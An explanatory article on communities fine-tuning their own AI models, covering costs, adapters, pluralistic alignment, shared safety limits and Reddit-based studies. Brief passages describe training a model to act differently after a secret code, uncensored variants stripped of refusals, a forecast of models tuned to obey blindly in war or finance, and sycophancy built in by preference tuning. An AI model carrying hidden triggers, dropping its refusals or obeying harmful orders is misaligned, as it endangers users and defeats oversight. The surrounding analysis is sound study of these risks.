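# Community fine-tuning of AI models and the fragmentation of AI values

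## What does it mean for a community to fine-tune its own model?

Community fine-tuning means training an existing AI language model further on a group's own writing or judgments, so that it answers more as members of the group would. The group may be a congregation, a profession, the speakers of a small language or the regulars of an internet forum. Few such groups could build a language model from scratch, but many can now afford to fine-tune one. The resulting community-tuned model can differ from the original in its opinions and in what it refuses to do.

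### From raw text to a tuned model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together determine how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers set the weights in stages. The first and by far the most expensive is pretraining, in which a training program adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Inkling, a model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, according to *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A model fresh from pretraining can continue a sermon or a chemistry lecture, but it makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions.

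The developer then trains the model on instructions paired with good answers. Safety training, which usually overlaps with this stage, teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably.

Outsiders can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model a group starts from is its base model, and anything derived from it by fine-tuning, merging or editing its weights is a variant. (Some developers use "base model" only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.) Most groups have good reason to start from a finished assistant. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup*, the guide to models on its tuning service, Tinker, recommends this to anyone who wants a model for a particular task or domain. So a community normally inherits the developer's safety training and taste in answers, and trains on top of both.

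In its simplest form fine-tuning uses pairs: a prompt x and an answer y that the group would be glad to see. Training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, write it in the standard way:

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

To calculate the loss, the training program takes the probability the model assigns to each token in the chosen answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, and adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, but only 0.7 if training raises its probability to 0.5. The program works through the pairs, adjusting the weights slightly each time to lower the loss.

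The formula has no term for values or for what the model should keep, so behaviour that the examples don't cover can change. Goel and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to train models to show a new habit only after a secret code. They had to add a second term that penalised any departure from the base model elsewhere, and on ordinary prompts they gave that term five times the weight of the new habit.

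In preference tuning, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better answer. Some methods train a separate scoring model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give high-scoring answers. Others skip the scoring model and directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both approaches usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Preference tuning suits groups whose members can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. It also lets them mark answers they dislike, which they can't do by supplying only good examples. A group can also write its principles into a constitution, which a model then uses to judge the answers.

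### Adapters, and what they cost

Updating every weight of a model requires powerful hardware, because the training program must hold several extra numbers in memory for each weight it may change. An adapter avoids most of this extra memory use. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights beside them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) describes this as adding BA, multiplied by a scaling factor, to a layer's weight matrix W, and training only the two thin matrices B and A.

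A matrix of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has two smaller matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), which together hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original. Their product, BA, can alter the layer in only eight independent directions, however long the training runs. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like its base. After training, a user can detach the adapter or swap in another group's without changing the original file.

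Estimates vary of how much quality a group loses by training an adapter instead of fine-tuning the full model. Alderete and colleagues review earlier comparisons in which adapters scored about two points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks on a small older model. On Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, only a much larger adapter, of rank 256, closed the gap in instruction tuning. In their own experiment, they trained models of 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning led by two to three percentage points at conventional settings, but on one of the two model designs the lead disappeared when the same search chose the learning rate for both methods. These results suggest that a group loses little by using an adapter, but they all come from tasks with right answers, and learning a group's outlook may be a different sort of problem.

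Fine-tuning is also very cheap. Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 rank-1 adapters for Qwen3-8B, a model of eight billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained each adapter on 270 question-answer pairs, with answers from another model that they had prompted to reply as a "big fan" of some topic. Each adapter had a different topic, such as the NBA, Lady Gaga or social democracy. Training one took 42 seconds on a single H100, a data-centre chip that rents for about $2 an hour, so each adapter cost a little over two cents and the full set about $110.

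Two cents is a lower bound. It excludes the cost of generating the answers and depends on training several adapters side by side, and a fondness for basketball is much simpler to learn than a moral tradition. Commercial prices are still low. According to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), Tinker has charged $0.44 per million tokens to train Qwen3-8B since July 2026. A club with a million words of archived discussion, roughly 1.3 million tokens, would pay about 60 cents for each pass through it.

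Choosing data, writing tests and discarding failed training runs account for most of the expense, but this work is getting cheaper too. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*, described how Inkling 2 Small, a newer model from Thinking Machines Lab, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B by itself in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. It wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its mistakes. The tuned model's prediction error on unseen data was about 15% lower than its base model's. A community would still have to decide for itself what counts as a good answer.

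### Instructions, documents or weights

Changing the weights is only one way to customise a model, and often not the best one. The simplest way is to put a written instruction, such as "answer as a Quaker elder would", before every conversation. This costs almost nothing and anyone can undo it, but in a long conversation the model may return to its usual manner. A group can go further with retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages in the group's own documents and adds them to the prompt. OpenAI makes the usual distinction that retrieval extends what a model knows, while fine-tuning customises how it behaves. Only changing the weights produces a variant, whose new behaviour persists without instructions in the prompt.

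A group that wants to change a model's weights can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and alter, and train it on its own or rented machines. The developer cannot take back the downloaded copy. The group can instead send its training examples to a company's tuning service, which trains the model and typically hosts it. The company can inspect the examples, refuse the job, or shut off the model.

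Companies do switch off the tuned models they host. OpenAI opened its self-serve tuning in August 2023, and thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models through it, but the company is now closing the service. Under OpenAI's published schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new jobs. Tuned models stop working when their base models are retired, so tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini will stop on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists six families of tuned models due to shut down in October, including those built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

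Other fine-tuning services continue. Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its existing customers, and *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reported in May that Google and Amazon still offered managed tuning of Gemini and of Anthropic's Claude. Tinker is growing, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announced in December 2025 that the service had dropped its waiting list and added a model with a trillion weights. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers previously had to hire an infrastructure team, find their own chips and debug their own failed runs. The company is describing a product it sells, but its account fits the prices above.

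Tinker also blurs the line between downloading and renting a model, since many of the models it tunes are open-weight. For example, Inkling's full weights are on Hugging Face, and customers can also tune it through Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A developer that wanted to control what communities do with Inkling could do so only for customers who kept using Tinker.

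### How many variants exist, and whose they are

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which descended from which. That count includes more than fine-tunes. In one family tree, which starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations, five of the eighteen direct descendants are fine-tunes. The other thirteen are quantizations, copies that store the same weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper machines. They are not made to change a model's opinions. About a third of all the models on the site have no descriptive card, so an outsider often cannot tell what a variant's maker altered, or why.

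Usage is far more concentrated than the supply of models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed Hugging Face's complete download history up to August 2025 and found that some 851,000 models accounted for 97.6% of downloads, while about a million others were rarely downloaded. The popular models are not all corporate. Unaffiliated individuals and international or online groups drew well over half of the downloads of models created in the final year of the data, although much of that share went to people who repackage other developers' models.

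The newest figures show that most new variants come from a few model families. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and the fine-tunes and adapters built on them, excluding repackaged copies. By February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 69% of new derivatives, against 11% for Meta's Llama. Models under ten billion weights, for which an adapter costs cents, made up about three quarters of downloads. The typical new variant is therefore small and starts from Qwen. It shares its inherited answers, and whatever safety training Alibaba gave Qwen, with most other variants released that month, so any weakness in that training spreads widely.

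None of these counts separates communities from companies, students and people trying things out, and nobody seems to have a good census of community models. Some projects serve speakers of particular languages. The national programme AI Singapore, for example, builds recent versions of SEA-LION by training open models such as Gemma and Llama further on Southeast Asian languages. Others serve professions, such as Meditron, which researchers at the Swiss university EPFL made by training Llama 2 on medical papers and clinical guidelines. Among hobbyist projects, Longpre and colleagues name the sd-concepts-library, a shared collection of add-ons for the image generator Stable Diffusion, as one that became prominent after late 2022. The best-known religious case, Magisterium AI, relies mainly on retrieval from Catholic Church documents rather than fine-tuning. In several of these cases an institution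 did the work on a group's behalf, so "community" is a loose term here.

### Two things called fragmentation

People who worry that community fine-tuning will fragment AI values may mean that models will come to disagree. This disagreement, called value divergence, may be legitimate on contested questions. A model tuned by a Catholic diocese and one tuned by a humanist association should give different answers about assisted dying, and if they didn't, at least one of them would have been tuned badly. The same goes for diet, child-rearing and the proper size of the state, though a chatbot that repeats one party's line raises separate concerns. Researchers can measure value divergence by asking two models the same value-laden questions and comparing how far their answers differ.

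Or they may mean the loss of common limits, the restrictions that every variant is meant to keep whatever its community believes. The diocese and the humanists both want a model that won't help a stranger make nerve gas or produce sexual images of children. The harmful-compliance rate measures this loss as the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Uncensored models, whose makers remove the refusals on purpose, are the clearest example.

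How far a variant's values diverge from its base model's is a poor guide to whether it will comply with harmful requests. A variant can keep its base model's politics but lose all its refusals, or it can take on devout or eccentric views and still refuse to discuss nerve gas. Values and refusals are not perfectly separate, since a drug charity and a primary school will disagree about how frankly a model should discuss doses. The harder problem is that the same weights produce both, and the ordinary fine-tuning loss protects neither. A group that sets out to change only its model's views on assisted dying may therefore also change how the model responds to requests for help with poisoning someone.

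## Should different communities have models with different values?

A diocese and a humanist association may reasonably want different answers about assisted dying, but they don't necessarily need different models. One model could explain both positions, or take whichever side its user asked for. Advocates of separate models need to show that such disagreements will last and that a shared model would handle them badly.

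### The quilt argument

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), who are mostly based at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, make the fullest case in *Societal and technological progress*. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of values. They suspect that much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, implicitly relies on this axiom. They consider it optional, like Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

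Without the axiom, disagreement is normal in a society rather than a mistake to correct. Leibo and colleagues borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt. The patches are communities, and the stitches are the courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise that let people who will never agree live together. For example, a judge's ruling can settle a dispute even if the loser still thinks it wrong.

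On this view, an AI system does badly when its behaviour doesn't suit the setting it is working in. A slightly offensive joke may be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical helpdesk. If a model can't tell which setting it is in, its designers have to make its behaviour acceptable in the strictest one, and Leibo and colleagues blame this for the bland corporate tone of many chatbots. They expect a single all-purpose system to stay bland even if it has every skill that specialised systems have.

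The proposed remedy, the appropriateness framework, has four principles. Contextual grounding means giving a system information about where it is working and for whom. Community customization lets each community shape the norms of the systems it uses, within "broader societal constraints". Continual adaptation means that systems keep learning from approval and disapproval after release. Polycentric governance spreads decisions among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

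Leibo and colleagues cite decent evidence that moral and political disagreements persist even when people have education, information and time to think. This evidence can't refute the axiom, which concerns ideal conditions that have never existed. But a parish choosing a model this year has to deal with the disagreements people have now.

A single standard also has to be based on someone's preferences. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that current training gives models the preferences of a narrow group, mostly Western, educated and rich, and that models then demean other people, reduce them to stereotypes or leave them out. They note that OpenAI researchers conceded in 2022 that no system could suit everyone's preferences. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) supports the general point with experiments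 in which the trained model's behaviour depended on who rated the answers, the rating scale and the method of combining conflicting ratings.

Consulting more people doesn't always change who decides. In one project that Peter and Devlin describe, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for Anthropic's models, but the company adopted only one of the principles they voted for.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, wants to move more of that power to the public. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang proposes community-scale assistants, tuned to a community's history, dialect and norms, that would mediate between global technology and local life. Their training would reward answers that people with opposing views find reasonable, as Community Notes on X favours notes that both sides rate as helpful. Tang's main example is Taiwan's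 response to a flood of AI-generated scam advertisements in 2024. Organisers sent 200,000 text messages at random, and 447 citizens, chosen to mirror the population, deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament backed new laws unanimously, and by Tang's account the advertisements were gone by 2025. The story is impressive, but it ended in one set of rules for the whole country, so it supports letting more people write a shared standard at least as well as it supports giving each community its own.

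### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a single model can reflect disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever viewpoint its user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

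P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x)

When asked question x, model M gives answer y with about the same probability as a member of group G.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference between three kinds of pluralistic model by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton-pluralistic model would explain all three positions. A steerable model would reason from the priority a user gave it, such as putting people with limited mobility first. A distributionally pluralistic model, asked the question many times, would give the three answers in the ratio 50:30:20.

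Overton pluralism doesn't require separate models. Ordinary chatbots already provide some of it, because their longer answers tend to include a few different perspectives, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to include them deliberately. The other two kinds of pluralism leave more room for community-tuned models. A steerable model has to get a viewpoint from somewhere, which could be an instruction, an adapter or a separate variant of the model. No model can match two populations with different opinions unless it has some indication of which one to match.

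Some designs combine a shared main model with separate community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes one called Modular Pluralism. The main model summarises the community models' responses to give an Overton answer, which covers the range of reasonable views. It selects one community model to take a particular viewpoint, and combines the models' token probabilities to match the views of a population. A community can therefore have its own model while its members still have access to other communities' models.

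Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each of these approaches requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, which viewpoints a model may adopt or which population it should match. They would allow safety restrictions on the range of reasonable answers, and suggest that developers may want to rule out steering a model towards hate speech. The approaches can also conflict. In the street example, an Overton-pluralistic model would mention the "no change" position every time, while a distributional one would give it as the answer only one time in five.

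Sorensen and colleagues also found that ordinary alignment training tends to make models less representative of a population's spread of views. They compared models before and after it on questions from international surveys, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when a model's answers are distributed exactly as people's are. The distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. These are small, old models, and a user who wants a consistent answer may not mind the change. But the result makes it hard to present a trained assistant's opinions as a neutral average.

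### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

The best-known hope of eventual agreement comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B. If most moral disagreements come from mistakes like Fred's, a community that trains its current opinions into a model may preserve errors its members would later reject.

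Leibo and colleagues treat this proposal as a leading example of the axiom they reject, but it depends less on agreement than that suggests. Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohered, and would leave options open where humanity's future choices were unpredictable. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He thought a grand unifying theory of morality was quite unlikely. He also suggested that preventing a narrow set of outcomes should take less consensus than steering towards one, although later in the same essay he moved this rule from the core design to the optional extras. A later statement of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives not being turned into paperclips as a very modest example of what nearly everyone might want. A few shared prohibitions of that kind would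 leave plenty of room for community-tuned models.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on humanity's long-term future, gives reasons to doubt that reflection would lead people to the same values. People with different values agree today about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. They also conform to avoid the consequences of dissent. The Mormon Church, for example, prohibited polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so even those who agree now could end up far apart after much more of it. The essay adds that people may come to rely on AI advisors trained in different ways, which would give their values more room to diverge.

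If AI advisors help produce disagreement, communities that each train one on their own writing may create some of the disagreement that justified the training. This complicates the case for community-tuned models, whose advocates start from disagreement as a fact about people. Forethought's essay describes partial agreement, combined with trade and compromise, as the most likely route to a very good future. That route would require communities, and any models acting for them, to remain able to bargain with one another.

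### From disagreement to separate weights

Set out in steps, the argument for community-controlled models runs roughly as follows:

1. Communities disagree about values, and discussion won't end the disagreement.
2. A model that behaves identically everywhere will therefore serve some communities badly.
3. So models should behave differently in different communities.
4. Each community should decide how models behave in its own setting.
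5. So each community should control the weights of its own model.

When people persistently disagree on a contested question, it is reasonable to conclude that models should behave differently for different communities, though sometimes an answer that lays out every side would do just as well. The claim that communities should decide how their models behave also needs a premise about power. Peter and Devlin supply it by arguing that companies that decide for everyone spread their own view of the world and strengthen their own position.

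A community can also decide how a model behaves by writing instructions for it, so the conclusion about weights doesn't follow. A helpdesk and a comedy-writing assistant can run on the same model with different instructions, and a few sentences can be enough to specify the model's setting, such as a library or a casino. More elaborate methods also don't change the weights once the model is in use. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes one that optimises a single instruction to balance several values, and another, called CoSA, that lets users change a model's safety settings without retraining it.

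Training has practical advantages over instructions. Instructions fade in long conversations, and one that only names a group may produce a caricature of that group. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a label alone is weak evidence of what a group's members think. Training on members' recorded judgments gives the model better evidence, but it can't recover opinions that nobody collected.

The political reason seems stronger. A company that hosts a model can override a group's instructions or withdraw the model altogether, as OpenAI is doing with its customers' tuned models. Peter and Devlin discuss a 2024 proposal by Varshney, who considers much commercial customisation superficial because it stays within the company's own moral framework. He proposes a library of community adapters for a common base model. A group becomes fully independent of a developer only when it can run the weights itself, but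 then the developer can no longer enforce safety limits, such as those on help with nerve gas, any more than it can impose its views on family life.

How much independence a group should have also depends on what the model is for. Peter and Devlin contrast two imagined cases. For a chatbot that advises voters, they favour a single system that presents a spectrum of political positions, because a separate model for each party could polarise voters. Parties and citizens would help design it under some central oversight. For video game characters, they would let communities train adapters that depict their own members, license them to game studios, and revoke the licence if a storyline is insulting. The cases differ because an election result binds everyone, whereas communities don't need one another's agreement about how their own members are portrayed.

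### Who speaks for a community?

The argument against a single national standard also applies within communities. Some Catholics in the diocese support assisted dying, and a bishop who chooses the training texts may leave their views out. A tuned model can misrepresent such people without anyone noticing. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a population with two equal subgroups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses these figures is badly wrong about both subgroups but still gets the overall average of 50% right. A community that compared only this average with a survey of its members would miss the error.

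Peter and Devlin would let subgroups split off. If some bankers disliked the banking community's model, they could form "bankers for Bitcoin" and train their own. This is easy for bankers, but Peter and Devlin accept that some communities lack the money, time or expertise to train an adapter. A teenager in a strict congregation would find it even harder to split off and train a model.

A community's shared norms can also be bad for its own members. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, concede that a sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as help people cooperate. A community-tuned model could give the community's leaders another way to enforce harmful norms. The limits that apply to all communities' models therefore need to protect members as well as outsiders. For example,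 a congregation's model shouldn't help the elders conceal abuse, even if they chose all the training data.

### Models tuned to defeat each other

Some groups will want a model that helps them win. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, warned of this in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023). It expected marketers to fine-tune models on whatever beat the competition, and Republicans and Democrats to train models that would anger their own supporters and weaken support for the other side. Eventually, it feared, models would replace people in military, political and financial chains of command. Soldiers have sometimes refused to launch nuclear weapons and fund managers have turned down dishonest profits, but a model tuned only to obey would launch the weapons and take the profits.

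The institute instead proposes one wise model that draws its authority from a vast public process. Participants would talk to a chatbot about what a model should consider when it answers a contentious question, and the chatbot would write each consideration on a "values card". Participants would then judge which considerations were wiser or more comprehensive. The institute would combine these judgments into a "moral graph" and use it to train the model.

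The warning is a forecast that the post doesn't support with any experiment. It is most convincing for groups that are already rivals, and has little bearing on speakers of a small language who want a model that uses their grammar properly. A shared model wouldn't end the race by itself. The institute admits that people prefer models that match their ideology and always obey, so a campaign that wanted a ruthless model could still download another one and tune it. The institute also says that its process isn't meant for contests that one side has to lose, and an election between Republicans and Democrats looks like one. The race is therefore a better argument for limiting what every model will do to other people than for having only one model.

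### Who would set the common limits?

Leibo and colleagues deny that their framework permits everything, and mention the condemnation of war crimes as a widely held principle. They expect the provider of a base model with many variants to "maintain fundamental safety guardrails" while others adapt the rest.

This answer is practical, but it fits poorly with the rest of their argument. They say that people can't reliably tell which of their own culture's principles other cultures would accept, and that any supposedly neutral minimum reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it. If so, a company's guardrails reflect the company's assumptions too. That company would often be Alibaba, since most new variants start from its Qwen models. A provider also can't maintain guardrails in a copy that a community has downloaded and altered.

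However, common limits may not require shared reasons. The diocese and the humanists can both rule out help with nerve gas without agreeing on why it is wrong. This works best for a short list of severe harms, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that forbidding takes less consensus than steering. It works less well as the list grows, because some groups see rules about drugs, hate speech or claims about elections as basic safety, while others see them as somebody else's politics. A citizens' assembly like Taiwan's might settle such questions within one country, but a religious or online community may have members in dozens of countries. Polycentric governance would divide the work among several authorities, but Leibo and colleagues don't say which should prevail when two conflict.

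Even a limit that nearly everyone supports can fail, because each group benefits from other groups' restraint whether or not it restrains itself. Leibo and colleagues describe this free-rider problem for AI safety in general, and it applies to anyone who tunes a model. Tang concedes that open models can make malicious use easier, and proposes that citizens check the integrity of community-scale assistants. Those checks might catch a careless community, but they would not cover a group that never agreed to take part.

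## How faithfully does a tuned model reflect its community?

The case for community-tuned models assumes that a model trained on, say, a congregation's writing will answer roughly as the congregation would. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on Reddit, where members of thousands of forums, called subreddits, vote comments up or down, leaving a public record of what each forum likes. Their results suggest that training a model on a group's judgments teaches it more than describing the group to it does. The models still make many mistakes, and votes are a crude record of what a community values.

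### Measuring the gap

Suppose that 70% of a community's members answer yes to a survey question, 20% say it depends and 10% say no. A model that researchers ask the same question many times answers yes 20% of the time, "it depends" 30% and no 50%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence reduces the difference between these two sets of shares, P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), to a single number. It compares each set with their average, M = (0.45, 0.25, 0.3):

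JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

For the community, the three terms of the sum are 0.4462, −0.0644 and −0.1585, which add up to 0.2233. For the model they are −0.2340, 0.0789 and 0.3685, which add up to 0.2134. Half of each gives a divergence of about 0.22 bits. The scale runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two sides have no answer in common. (The Jensen–Shannon distance, which Sorensen and colleagues used to compare models with survey respondents, is the square root of the divergence.)

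The same calculation can measure how far apart two models are in their values, or how far apart two communities are. *Handle with CARE* (2026) uses it to compare the tone of reactions in 207 subreddits (21,321 pairs), and checks whether subreddits that are far apart stay far apart when a model imitates them. The imitations of community attitudes improved greatly when the prompt described the community, especially with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a recent Google model.

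The measure ignores the order of the answers, so a shift from yes to no counts the same as a shift from yes to "it depends". A model can also score well without having learned anything about the group. If opinion in most communities is fairly evenly split, a model that predicts an even split everywhere will be close for most of them.

### Learning from Reddit votes

In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 items from 6,919 subreddits. In one task, a model was given a profile of a subreddit and a post from it, then picked which of about four comments the members had liked best. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, with 40.3% correct, and GPT-4o scored 38.6%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The other tasks were to predict how the votes divided, to write a reply in the community's style, and to name the community behind a set of votes.

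GPT-4o got 84% right on the naming task, but mostly by recognising the subject and vocabulary of the posts, since it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei hid the votes. On the vote-prediction task, a low divergence can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest of any model, 0.11, yet it put the most popular comment first less than 10% of the time, and its rankings had almost no relation to the real ones. Predicting a nearly even split every time would produce that pattern.

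Accuracy was also worse for subreddits with fewer subscribers. This is unfortunate because small groups probably have the most reason to want their own model. Models did better with a community's raw conversations than with a summary of them.

All 17 models worked from a written profile, so these scores show how well general models can imitate communities on request. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared that approach with training. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half valued (the top 5% by score in their subreddit) and half ordinary (the bottom 70%), and tested how well models could distinguish them. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random valued comment above a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

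| Model | Training on Reddit votes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its best prompt | None | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B with an adapter | Yes | 0.65–0.71 |
| ModernBERT, one model for all 15 subreddits | Yes | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, one model per subreddit | Yes | 0.74 |

ModernBERT is a small model that classifies text rather than writing it. Gemma, with four billion weights, is much smaller than GPT-4o but outperformed it after training on the votes. Training a separate model for each subreddit helped much less. Across the four kinds of model that Goyal and colleagues trained both ways, separate training raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.04, and scores varied by about that much between subreddits. VASTU is therefore good evidence for training on community judgments, but it only weakly supports the claim that each community needs its own model.

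With a plain prompt, the general models missed more than 80% of the valued comments. They rejected short jokes, swearing and shared references popular on gaming forums, apparently because they applied a generic idea of quality. The wording of the prompt may explain part of this failure. It asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half of the test comments were, so a model that applied the figure literally would rarely answer yes. Better prompts cut the misses by nearly 30 percentage points. The comments also date from 2016 and 2017, and a forum's tastes can change a lot in ten years.

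Recognising what a community likes and writing as its members would are different skills. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained adapters for Llama 2 7B on over a million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits, with the subreddit's name in front of each question. Human judges guessed which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. They chose the answer from the model trained with names 46.5% of the time and the answer from a model trained without them 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The lead was widest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. In another test, judged by GPT-4, answers the model wrote when given the right subreddit's name beat those it wrote when given a wrong one in all five subject areas.

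The judges were mostly stand-ins for community members. Only 58% used the subreddit they judged for even occasionally, and the judges agreed with one another only moderately. Here too, many subreddits shared one set of model weights, and the subreddit's name in the prompt specified the audience.

### Different raters, slightly different models

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used recruited raters, whereas Reddit votes come from anyone who chooses to vote. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers then tuned seven models on ratings from contrasting groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

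Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models tuned on White and on Black participants' ratings was 0.046. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. These differences were statistically significant but small compared with the effect of tuning itself, which reduced toxicity by 0.242 when Ali and colleagues used everyone's ratings. When they used only the majority's rating of each answer, tuning reduced toxicity by 0.158. For toxicity, how the ratings were combined mattered more than whether men or women gave them.

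Members of the same group also often disagreed about how toxic an answer was. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model tuned on "conservative" ratings is therefore trained on often conflicting judgments of the same answer.

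A difference between two tuned models does not show that either resembles the people behind it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two models, one tuned to prefer coastal sports teams and the other southern ones. Both gave more varied answers to political questions than their base model did, but their answers were similar to each other. The tuning changed the models' political answers without making them match the politics of either region's fans.

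A stricter test is whether a model reproduces a group's spread of opinion. In principle, ordinary fine-tuning should encourage this. If 60% of members choose A and 40% choose B, and each member's answer is a separate training example, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports success using this approach to train adapters for models of up to four billion weights. Training used as many as 4.7 million survey answers, far more than most communities have.

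A model tuned on survey data can also score well on accuracy without reproducing how much people's answers differ. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports on a 70-billion-parameter model tuned on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. On one question, the model gave the same answer for every respondent, although real people's answers varied substantially, and its accuracy was still 79%.

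Preference tuning can build this failure into a model. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes a procedure that uses pairs of answers, in which the group's most common answer is always the winner and some other answer is always the loser. The pairs don't show whether 55% or 95% of the group supported the winning answer.

### Why models from different makers sound alike

Communities also start from models that strongly resemble each other, and tuning has to overcome this. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used some of the same phrases when asked to describe an iPhone case.

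Those percentages are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 even when the two answers contained different ideas. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Without a matching set of human answers, nobody can tell how much of the rest is specific to AI.

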